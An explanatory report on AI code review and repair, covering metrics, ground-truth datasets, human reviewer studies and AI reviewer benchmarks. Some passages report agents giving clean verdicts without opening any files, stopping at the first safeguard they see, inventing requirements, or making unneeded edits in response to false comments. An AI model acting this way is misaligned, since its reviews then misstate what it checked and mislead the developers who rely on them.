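# Can AI systems reliably audit and repair code written by other AI systems?

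## What auditing and repairing code involves, and how success is measured

Auditing code means examining it for faults, either in one proposed change or across a whole codebase (all of a program's source files). Repairing code means changing it to remove a known fault without breaking anything else. Programmers have long done both by hand, with help from automatic tools. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now write much of the world's new software faster than people can read it, so companies have begun to give the checking and fixing to AI systems too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme version, a "lights-off" factory where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

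A system can be good at finding faults but poor at fixing them, or the reverse, so it helps to follow a single fault from start to finish.

### One fault, five steps

Take an invented program for a weather station. It keeps the day's 24 hourly temperatures in an array, a row of numbered slots in memory, with slot 0 for midnight. A programmer adds a function that looks up the temperature at a given hour:

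```c
int temperature_at(int *temps, int count, int hour) {
    if (hour < count)
        return temps[hour];
    return NO_READING;
}
```

The function rejects hours 24 and 300 because the array only has slots 0 to 23, but it accepts hour −3 because it doesn't check the lower bound. The program then reads whatever is in memory just before the array and returns it as a temperature. The first example in MITRE's *CWE-125*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has nearly the same mistake.

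A bug is behaviour that departs from what the software is expected to do. This definition depends on somebody knowing what to expect. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a bug discoverable only if a reader can work out the expected behaviour from the project's own files, such as its documentation, data types or tests.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term a little more widely, to cover any weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Whether the missing check is a vulnerability depends on where the hour comes from. If it comes from the station's own clock, nobody outside can make it negative. If a web page passes along whatever a visitor types, the visitor can enter a negative hour and read pieces of the server's memory. MITRE lists cryptographic keys among the secrets that this can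 expose.

First, a reviewer has to notice and report the fault. The programmer submits the function as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the main code. The reviewer does not know in advance where a bug may be or what type it is. *CR-Bench* (2026) uses this to distinguish reviewing from fixing a bug that someone has already described. A static analysis tool could do this job. It looks for dangerous patterns in source code without running the code, by tracing how data travel from an input (the visitor's request) to a risky operation (the array lookup).

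An AI reviewer is often an agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the agent receives the change, its title and description, and a copy of the whole project to search and experiment in. It then lists its findings in order of severity. A good finding here would name the file and line and explain that a negative hour makes the code read outside the array.

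An audit of a whole codebase has no proposed change to start from. Auditors often use fuzzing, in which a tool runs the program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. A fuzzer that generates random values for hours would soon try a negative one.

The second step is to confirm the finding, which so far is only an assertion. For a vulnerability, the usual evidence is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw exists by triggering it. Here the PoC is the number −3. This input may not crash the program, which might return 7,214, or a believable 12, and carry on. Many memory errors cause a crash, but *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains that others let the program run to the end with a wrong result.

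Sanitizers halt a program when a memory error occurs. According to the documentation for LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a widely used one, the compiler builds extra checks into the program, which then typically runs at half speed and stops at the first bad access with a report of where it happened. A sanitizer still needs an input that reaches the faulty line, so a failed attempt to trigger a fault proves little. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *VulValidate* that the search may have covered too few inputs or watched for the wrong symptom.

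Confirming a finding takes effort, but skipping that step makes work for other people. Repeated false alarms can quickly erode developers' trust in a tool, according to *WitnessGym* (2026). *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, describes volunteer maintainers and security teams under strain because serious reports arrive mixed with poor ones.

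Third, someone writes a patch, the set of edits offered as a repair. The correct patch changes the condition to `hour >= 0 && hour < count`. An agent would typically open the file, look for other code that calls the function, make the edit, run the program, read the output and try again if something broke.

The fourth step, checking the patch, is harder than it looks. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler says a fix must remove the vulnerability fully, introduce no others, and preserve the program's functionality. Two bad patches for the weather station show why one check is not enough. Suppose a patch returns "no reading" whenever the hour equals −3. The PoC no longer works, but an hour of −4 still triggers the vulnerability. This is patch overfitting, where a patch passes the checks at hand without correctly repairing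 the fault. Now suppose a patch requires `hour > 0 && hour < count`. It blocks every negative number, but it also rejects hour 0, so the station can no longer return the midnight temperature.

A test suite is a stored collection of tests that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. It would catch the lost midnight bug only if one of its tests covers hour 0. Semantic validation means checking that a patched program still behaves as intended on ordinary inputs. Lieret and colleagues require a repair to pass both the project's own test suite and a set of hidden tests, at least one of which failed before the repair.

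Finally, a maintainer or an automatic rule merges the change into the main code. The people who run weather stations are not safe until they install the new version. Merging is the last chance to catch mistakes from earlier steps before they reach every user who installs it.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 proposed changes, of which 10 contain a fault and 90 are sound. The reviewer flags 6 of the faulty changes and 9 of the sound ones.

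| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound changes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 90 sound code changes and 10 faulty ones, and files 15 reports, 6 of them correct. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 6 of 15, or 40%. The other nine reports are false alarms. "False alarm rate" can mean either the share of sound changes that drew a false alarm (9 of 90, or 10%) or the share of reports that were false (9 of 15, or 60%). A vendor might prefer to quote the 10%, but 60% of the reports a developer has to read are false.

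Accuracy alone is not very useful when faults are rare. This reviewer gave the right verdict on 87 of 100 changes, but a reviewer that approved everything would have been right on 90, because only 10 were faulty.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48, or 48%. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a perfect score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. Flagging all 100 changes would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is 18%.

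Precision also depends on how common faults are. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 changes of which only 20 are faulty, it catches 12 faults and raises 98 false alarms, and its precision falls from 40% to about 11%. So two precision figures are comparable only if the reviewers faced a similar mix of good and bad code. Some tests include only faulty changes, so they can measure recall but not how often a reviewer flags sound code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test on computer-chip designs, instead pairs every faulty design with a correct one for the same specification and reports missed bugs and wrongly rejected designs separately.

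A real review may include eight comments on one pull request, and the scorer has to decide which of them, if any, describes the known fault. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, first compare file names, line numbers (with five lines' leeway) and the type of problem, then have a language model judge the unclear cases. Yang and colleagues use three models as judges and take the majority vote. They also count a fault as found only if it appears among the first few findings, because a developer will not read fifty. Mahmud notes that when a test scores only the verdict, "buggy" counts as correct even if the defect described in the explanation does not exist.

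F1 also gives equal weight to a misspelt error message and a leaked password. Kumar and colleagues therefore report a second version, in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one and a low-severity finding counts half as much as a medium one. These weights are a judgement call, and different ones could change the reviewers' ranking.

Repair is usually scored more simply, by the share of faults that a system fixes. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as a fix. A score that only requires blocking one proof-of-concept exploit will be higher than one that also requires the rest of the program to work.

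### Where the right answers come from

All these measures need ground truth, a list of which code is faulty. No complete list exists for any large program, so researchers compile partial ones from planted faults, faults that developers later fixed, or expert judgement.

Planting faults takes the least work. A researcher takes working code and breaks it, for example by deleting a check or turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". The researcher then knows exactly where the fault is and has the original as the correct version. But planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found this for fuzzers, and Mahmud found it for AI reviewers who saw planted and real faults in the same designs. He suggests that a planted fault often changes a single visible symbol, whereas a fault written by a language model sits inside code generated to look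 right. Planted changes may also be much smaller than real pull requests, in which case a gap in scores could come from size as much as from the nature of the fault.

Faults that developers later fixed are almost certainly real. Researchers search a project's history for bug fixes, find the earlier change that last touched the repaired lines, and ask whether a reviewer would have caught the fault in that change. This tracing can identify the wrong change. If someone tidied the weather function last year, the history shows that edit as the last change to the line, even though the check was already missing. Another weakness is that fixes in public projects may have been in the model's training data.

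The larger problem is that the list omits faults nobody has fixed yet, so a reviewer who finds one is marked down for a false alarm. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on its list of 18 months of fixes, even a perfect finder of the bugs that maintainers would eventually fix could reach a precision of only 26% to 47%. A low precision score on such a list may therefore be a poor measure of how many reports are wrong.

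Security datasets built from fixes can also label code as vulnerable when it isn't. A security patch often changes several functions, some of them only incidentally, and many datasets label every one of them vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three well-known datasets and found actual vulnerabilities in only 39, 47 and 65 of them. The label "not vulnerable" is even less reliable. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), it usually means only that nobody has reported a vulnerability.

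Expert judgement can cover faults that no history records and recognise valid findings that aren't on any list. Many tests draw on this judgement by using comments that human reviewers left on old pull requests. Yang and colleagues object that these comments include nitpicks that code authors accepted to avoid conflict, and omit valid points the reviewers missed. Asking experts to judge each case afresh is better but slow, and the experts disagree. Paina and colleagues had a person and an AI agent separately check 100 bugs from their list. The person rejected 12 and the agent 17, but they agreed on only six of those rejections. The team kept the whole list because the agreement was barely better than chance.

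Running the code settles some, but not all, of these disputes. Mahmud found six "faulty" designs that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. If they had not been removed, reviewers who correctly approved them would have been scored as missing bugs.

### What "reliable" has to specify

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes an international standard that defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Any claim that a system is reliable therefore needs to state the task, because a reviewer's success on twenty-line changes to a public web library does not show how well it would do on a company's private payment system.

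Judging reliability also requires an error rate, but an average does not show whether failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random. The predictable agent is easier to work with, because people can take over the tasks it cannot do. The paper proposes separate measures of whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with small changes in wording or conditions, predicts when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the damage when it fails. Adding a second reviewer may lower the error rate, but by less than its own score suggests if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults (correlated errors).

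False alarms and missed faults also differ in their consequences. In the example of 100 changes, if a developer needs twenty minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the nine of them take three hours. In the weather station's software, the four missed faults might do nothing worse than put an odd temperature on a web page. In the software of an insulin pump, one of them could kill someone, and three hours would be a trivial amount of time to spend catching it. The same reviewer, with 60% recall and 40% precision, could be a sensible choice for the weather station and unacceptable as the only check on the pump.

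## How many defects human reviewers find

Human reviewers miss faults too, so an AI reviewer that catches 60% of them may not be less reliable than a person. In two controlled experiments, between 3% and 65% of human reviewers noticed a given security flaw when they weren't told what to look for. The rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw and on the instructions.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

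In the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1976, Michael Fagan set out a formal procedure for reviewing code, which he called inspection. Developers other than the author study the code, then meet to go through it together under set rules. According to *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016), Fagan found that developers discovered most of the defects during the meeting itself.

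Reviews of this era appear to have caught a large share of defects. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites an estimate by Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* compares many ways of finding bugs, including several kinds of review and testing. These methods caught about 40% of bugs on average, and no single method typically caught more than 75%. McConnell draws partly on Capers Jones, who sorted the methods into design inspection, code inspection, quality assurance and testing. The best result from any one of these was 68%, but organisations that used all four caught 99% on average, presumably because each method catches some bugs that the others miss.

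These percentages are probably too high. Researchers often calculated them by dividing the number of bugs that one method found by the number that anyone reported, which leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. In one experiment that avoided this problem, programmers used various techniques to search a program with 15 known bugs. They found five on average, and nobody found more than nine.

Inspection meetings are hard to schedule, and most organisations now use a lighter review process. Typically, the author uploads a change and picks one or more reviewers, who read it when they have time and comment on specific lines. The author then uploads a new version, and this repeats until the reviewers approve. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, warn that this approach dropped the structure and checks that had kept inspection reliable, and that its results are less predictable.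 The 60% estimate therefore may not apply to a modern pull request.

Reading speed also limits how many defects people can catch. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post that draws on the 2010 book *Making Software*, estimates that reviewers find roughly one defect every ten minutes. That rate holds only for the first hour of reviewing in a day, and only if the reviewer reads no more than about 300 lines in that hour. At that pace, a 3,000-line change from an AI agent would take ten hours to review, nine more than the daily hour for which the estimate holds.

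### Most review comments are not about bugs

Many of the defects that reviewers report have no effect on what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software, and 371 from 23 reviews by students on a university course. About 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible function. The researchers call these evolvability defects, meaning flaws such as a misleading name or duplicated code that make a program harder to understand or change. The programmers had already tested their code before review, which had presumably removed some of the functional bugs.

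Evolvability defects still make software more expensive to maintain. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers worked on two systems that did the same job, but one was better structured than the other. Adding a feature to the poorly structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

A human reviewer's precision depends heavily on what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe Siy and Votta's earlier analysis of 130 inspection sessions, in which 18% of the findings were functional defects, 60% were evolvability defects and 22% were false alarms. Precision was 78% if every real flaw counts, but 18% if only flaws that make the program fail count.

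*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. This figure is often used to argue that code review doesn't work, but as Entropic Thoughts points out, it is not a detection rate. Suppose a change contains three faults. A reviewer who leaves 20 comments, three of which identify the three faults, has found every fault, even though only 15% of the comments concern defects. A reviewer who leaves a single comment, about one of the faults, has found only a third of them, even though 100% of the comments concern defects. The share of comments that concern defects depends on how much else a reviewer writes, and calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many faults the reviewer missed.

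### Experiments with planted security flaws

Researchers who plant the faults themselves know how many there are to find. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reported an online experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told participants only that the study was meant to improve code review, and did not mention security.

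The code given to 80 of the participants contained an SQL injection vulnerability. The program pasted user input straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in part of a command and change what the database did. Of these participants, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 reviewed code with a flaw much like the one in the weather station. The program let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number was positive, so anyone who "bought" −5 days would receive money instead of paying it. Only 14 people (21%) noticed. Both flaws are about equally simple to repair, but reviewers can recognise SQL injection by its familiar pattern, whereas they had to work out the problem with negative purchases for themselves.

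Carelessness doesn't fully explain the misses. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in everyone's code, and 76 of the 146 participants found it. Those who did were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it. Of the 52 who had missed the negative purchase, only 7 did. That left 60 people, 41% of the total, who never found the vulnerability. The warning probably helped, but no participants reviewed the code a second time without it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

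In a 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups and giving the groups different instructions from the start. All participants reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' private details to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

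| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Many more people found the flaws when they were asked for a security review. The paper reports the effect as "eight times more likely", but this is a ratio of odds, and the share of people who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. The share who found the logging flaw rose more steeply, but its starting figure of 3% is based on one person.

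The checklists made no significant difference beyond that, even the short one with only relevant questions. A checklist can prompt a reviewer to ask whether an algorithm is safe, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Earlier research on inspection checklists had mixed results. In one study, students who used a checklist caught more issues and raised half as many false alarms, but several other studies found no difference.

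Specific knowledge seems to matter more than years in the job. The one uninstructed participant who spotted the logging flaw worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about that mistake. Two security engineers who tried the task in advance found both flaws. In the holiday experiment, people did better if they often reviewed code or habitually thought about vulnerabilities while programming, but years of professional experience had no significant effect.

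Di Biase and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment that also found no link between experience and success. Its researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Prompting might likewise increase false reports along with real ones. The two experiments by Braz and colleagues don't show whether it does, because they measured only whether participants found the planted flaws.

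### What Chromium's reviewers caught and missed

Real projects provide a check on these artificial tasks. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, requires a review of every change and keeps public records of its reviews and vulnerabilities. Di Biase and colleagues read a random sample of 1,155 reviewers' comments from 2014 and found that 11 of them, about 1%, raised a security concern. Like Microsoft's 15%, this figure is a share of comments, so it could be low because vulnerabilities are rare, because reviewers overlook them, or both.

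The same researchers compared 71 security flaws that reviewers had caught with 114 that they had missed. Pointer and memory mistakes typical of C++ made up 29% of the missed flaws but only 11% of those caught. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in another visitor's browser, made up 10% of the missed flaws and 21% of those caught. The researchers suspect that Chromium's reviewers are more alert to browser-specific dangers than to those of C++. This surprised them, because a reader can often spot a C++ mistake from the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code.

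A larger study of Chromium OS, Google's related operating system, suggests the opposite. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers did best when a few lines of code were enough to reveal the problem. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly. They did worst when they had to run the code or understand a large part of the program, catching 9 of 81 failures to validate input and 3 of 65 cases where a program used a resource after releasing it.

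These fractions are not detection rates for Chromium OS as a whole, because the researchers found the defects that reviewers caught by searching comments for security keywords, and took the missed ones from a bug database. The balance between the two depends on how well each search worked. The keywords included the names of several dangerous functions, which would have made caught defects involving those functions especially easy to find. The exact percentages therefore mean little, though the difference between types is large enough that it is probably real.

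Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a defect if the change touched many directories, and more likely to catch it if the change was itself a bug fix. Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss defects.

Adding more reviewers may not help either. In an analysis of 159,254 Chromium reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. This conflicts with Linus's law, the open-source saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow. Files were safer when their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the main risks were reviewers who lacked security experience or did not know their collaborators well. Difficult, risky files may also attract more reviewers, which could explain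 the correlation.

Other evidence on the number of reviewers is weak. Di Biase and colleagues found 71 reviews in which reviewers caught a security issue, and 39 of these had more than two reviewers. This means little without knowing how often Chromium reviews in general had that many. In the Chromium OS data, the number of reviewers had no significant effect.

### When reviewers think an AI wrote the code

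All of these studies used code written by people. Reviewers might read AI-written code more suspiciously, or trust it too much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI, but people had written all the code before such tools were widespread. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label and not from the code.

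Participants spent longer looking at a passage when they thought an AI had written it, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said they judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt shown in the label, for example to check whether the code did what it asked.

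Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not measure how many the participants found. Earlier eye-tracking research linked looking longer at buggy code to finding more bugs, so the extra time may help. The experiment also cannot show how well people review real AI-written code, which may contain different faults from human-written code.

### Comparing an AI reviewer with these people

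A fair comparison between human and AI reviewers requires similar instructions. An AI reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities should be compared with the 46% and 61% of people who found the two website flaws when given similar instructions, not with the 3% and 21% who found them without that hint. Contests in which people and models review the same changes can control for this by giving both the same instructions.

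Familiarity with the code matters too. In both online experiments, volunteers reviewed a stranger's code in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. A maintainer who knows the project and will have to work with the code afterwards might do better. In the Microsoft data that Entropic Thoughts discusses, developers found only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but 67% by the third review. On the other hand, the experimental changes were short and self-contained, and vulnerabilities are harder to spot in a change that spreads across many directories. The volunteers may also have been unusually motivated, since fewer than a third of those who opened either study were included in the results.

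The experimental percentages also describe one person working alone, while many projects require two or more reviewers. If 21% of developers notice a negative purchase, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen developers notices it is about 51% (1 − 0.79³). The chance is probably lower for three colleagues with the same training and habits, because they are likely to miss the same defects.

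## Having a model review a proposed change

The simplest AI reviewer makes one call to a language model. When a programmer opens a pull request, a script sends the model the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes), asks it to find problems, and posts its answer as comments. This is quick, but the model can't see the rest of the program. For the weather station, the diff would show that the new function accepts negative hours, but not whether the web page that calls it already rejects them.

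*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. The researchers found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

In one design, the model criticises its own draft review and revises it before anyone sees it. Another design divides the work among specialised reviewers. Cloudflare found that its simple first version suggested adding things to functions that already had them, so it switched to up to seven reviewers covering areas such as security, performance and documentation.

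### Deciding which comments to post

A model can list possible problems with almost any change, so the reviewer needs a rule for which ones to post. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of each finding against its expected cost:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the cost saved by catching the fault, V is the cost of having a person check the finding, and F is the extra damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. Rearranging the formula shows that a comment is worth posting if p is greater than (V + F) ÷ (S + F).

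Suppose that catching the negative-hour bug saves two hours of later work, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage. The comment is worth posting if the reviewer is more than 15% sure that the bug is real (20 ÷ 130). For a misspelt message that would take 15 minutes to fix later, the threshold is 80% (20 ÷ 25). If a fault would take less time to deal with later than the comment takes to check, even a correct comment wastes time.

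OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. OpenAI's developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For the insulin pump, where S is very large, the same formula would justify posting almost any suspicion. The formula depends on a realistic estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may not be realistic.

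### How many faults AI reviewers catch

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and fixes from Python projects, back to the pull requests that introduced them. It then tested nine AI reviewers on 174 of these pull requests. The best two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with a self-criticism step, found about 33% of the known bugs. Self-criticism helped all four models tested with it, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

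Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that tried it for a week and liked the comments could easily overestimate how many bugs it was catching.

The two best reviewers found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, but only 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones. These are older models, and the strongest ones available at the end of 2026 may well find more. However, the researchers had used Claude Opus 4.5 to remove bugs it judged impossible to infer from the code, so the 33% applies only to the bugs that remained.

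Public collections also contain few of the mistakes peculiar to one company's code, such as misuse of an internal library. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) therefore uses vulnerabilities from Airbnb's production code. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb engineers had reported them, and Airbnb had confirmed and fixed them. An AI assistant suggested which pull request had introduced each vulnerability, and one author checked the matches by hand, which left 40 pull requests.

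The agents received the same instructions as Airbnb's live review system. They could read files, list folders and search file names, and were not told whether a change contained a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on an agent's findings would have largely removed the known vulnerability. In a second test, the agents audited the codebase as it stood just before each of 49 fixes.

| Model | Found when reviewing the pull request | Found when auditing the codebase |
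|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |

The samples are small, and each figure comes from a single run. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have helped it.

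The agents' logs help explain the misses. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening a single file. Most of these were tiny changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter, but even an edit that small can remove a permission check. Sonnet 4.6 explored much more, but it often stopped when it saw a safeguard nearby, without checking that the safeguard covered the code in question. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both noticed the same odd piece of code. Sonnet described it as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it, without logging in, to carry out a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

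The instructions probably account for some of the misses too. The pull request instructions told the agents to prefer missing a theoretical problem to reporting noise. When Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 missed a vulnerability in a pull request, they reported nothing 74% of the time. The codebase audit instructions called for a wider search, included worked examples, and gave the agents a list of files to start from. The higher scores in that test therefore don't show that auditing a codebase is easier than reviewing a change.

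Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms, because their list of vulnerabilities is incomplete.

### Rejecting correct code

An AI reviewer can also report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models had to decide from the description and the code alone, without running anything, whether each solution met the requirement. One of the three prompts asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected version of any rejected code.

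This table gives the share of correct solutions that three of the models rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted none of the 164 faulty solutions, down from 4, but it rejected 120 correct solutions, up from 43. At these error rates, in a batch of 100 changes of which 10 are faulty, the share of rejected changes that are actually faulty would fall from about 29% to 13%.

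One of the two smaller open models showed the opposite effect on HumanEval, rejecting fewer correct solutions when it had to explain its verdict. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the models could not use the written explanation to reach a better decision. Jin and Chen mention earlier work in which models did better when they analysed the code before giving a verdict.

When the models rejected correct code, they claimed a logic error in 48% of their explanations, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, they invented a requirement that was not in the task. They rarely complained about style or speed. Some rejections may have been defensible, because a short description can have more than one reasonable interpretation.

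Running the code removed many of these false alarms. Jin and Chen ran each rejected solution and the model's proposed fix on the task's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. If the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or failed, they overturned the rejection. With the longest prompt, this reduced the average share of correct HumanEval solutions that the models rejected from 55% to 16%, but most models also accepted slightly more faulty code. These tasks came with tests, though, and a newly written feature may not have good ones.

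False alarms can do more damage when another AI system acts on them than when a person reads them, because a person might dismiss them and lose only a few minutes. In an experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub Copilot reviewed five pull requests that needed no changes, and two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, then responded to its comments. Each model made unnecessary edits to the code in 12 of 15 runs.

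### Why product rankings disagree

Companies that sell AI reviewers often publish rankings of them. In March 2026, Bansal (2026), in *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark*, announced that CodeRabbit had the highest F1 in a test by Martian, an AI research company that doesn't sell a reviewer. Two competitors tested the same product and got much lower scores:

| Test | What counts as a real fault | Recall | Precision | F1 |
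|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martian, online | Whatever developers fixed after the review | 53.5% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Entelligence | Problems that AI models agreed on and staff checked | 49.2% | 24.8% | 33.0% |
| Tenki | 122 known bugs in 50 pull requests | 28.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

Martian's *Code Review Bench* has two parts. The online part, which produced the 51.2%, samples recent GitHub pull requests that an AI tool has reviewed. A language model lists the tool's suggestions and the developer's subsequent fixes, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion.

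A fault that nobody notices doesn't affect this recall figure. Suppose a change has four faults, and the tool reports two. The developer fixes both, along with a third that she found herself, and nobody notices the fourth. The tool's online recall is two of three, or 67%, although it found only half of the faults. Precision in this test depends on what the developer chooses to act on, so a style suggestion counts as a success if she accepts it, and a warning about a real bug counts as a failure if she ignores it.

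Tenki's *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) instead recreated 50 old pull requests that had introduced bugs. A tool gets credit for a comment only if at least two of three AI judges agree that it is on the faulty line, identifies the bug and explains its impact. CodeRabbit comments a lot, so it could lose more precision than a quieter tool if Tenki's list of bugs is incomplete.

The scores fit this explanation. CodeRabbit's precision was about 25% in both competitors' tests, which used fixed lists, and about twice that in the test based on developers' behaviour. The tests also used different pull requests, so the difference in answer keys may not explain the whole gap. Martian's own fixed-list test used 50 pull requests from the same five projects as Tenki's, and Bansal acknowledges that CodeRabbit's F1 was lower there too.

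Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* (2026) used the same five projects but compiled its list of bugs from AI reviews. Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 each reviewed the changes, and the company kept the problems that at least two of them raised, after staff checked them. The list therefore excludes any bug that all three models missed, which probably makes AI reviewers look better than they are, especially those built on similar models.

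Both competitors came first in their own tests. Tenki's F1 was 41.7%, less than one point above Devin's, a coding agent that Tenki lists in a separate table "for reference". Entelligence found 30 of the 67 bugs listed in its test. Three rivals found more, but Entelligence had a higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms. A ranking that gave more weight to missed bugs could have put another tool first.

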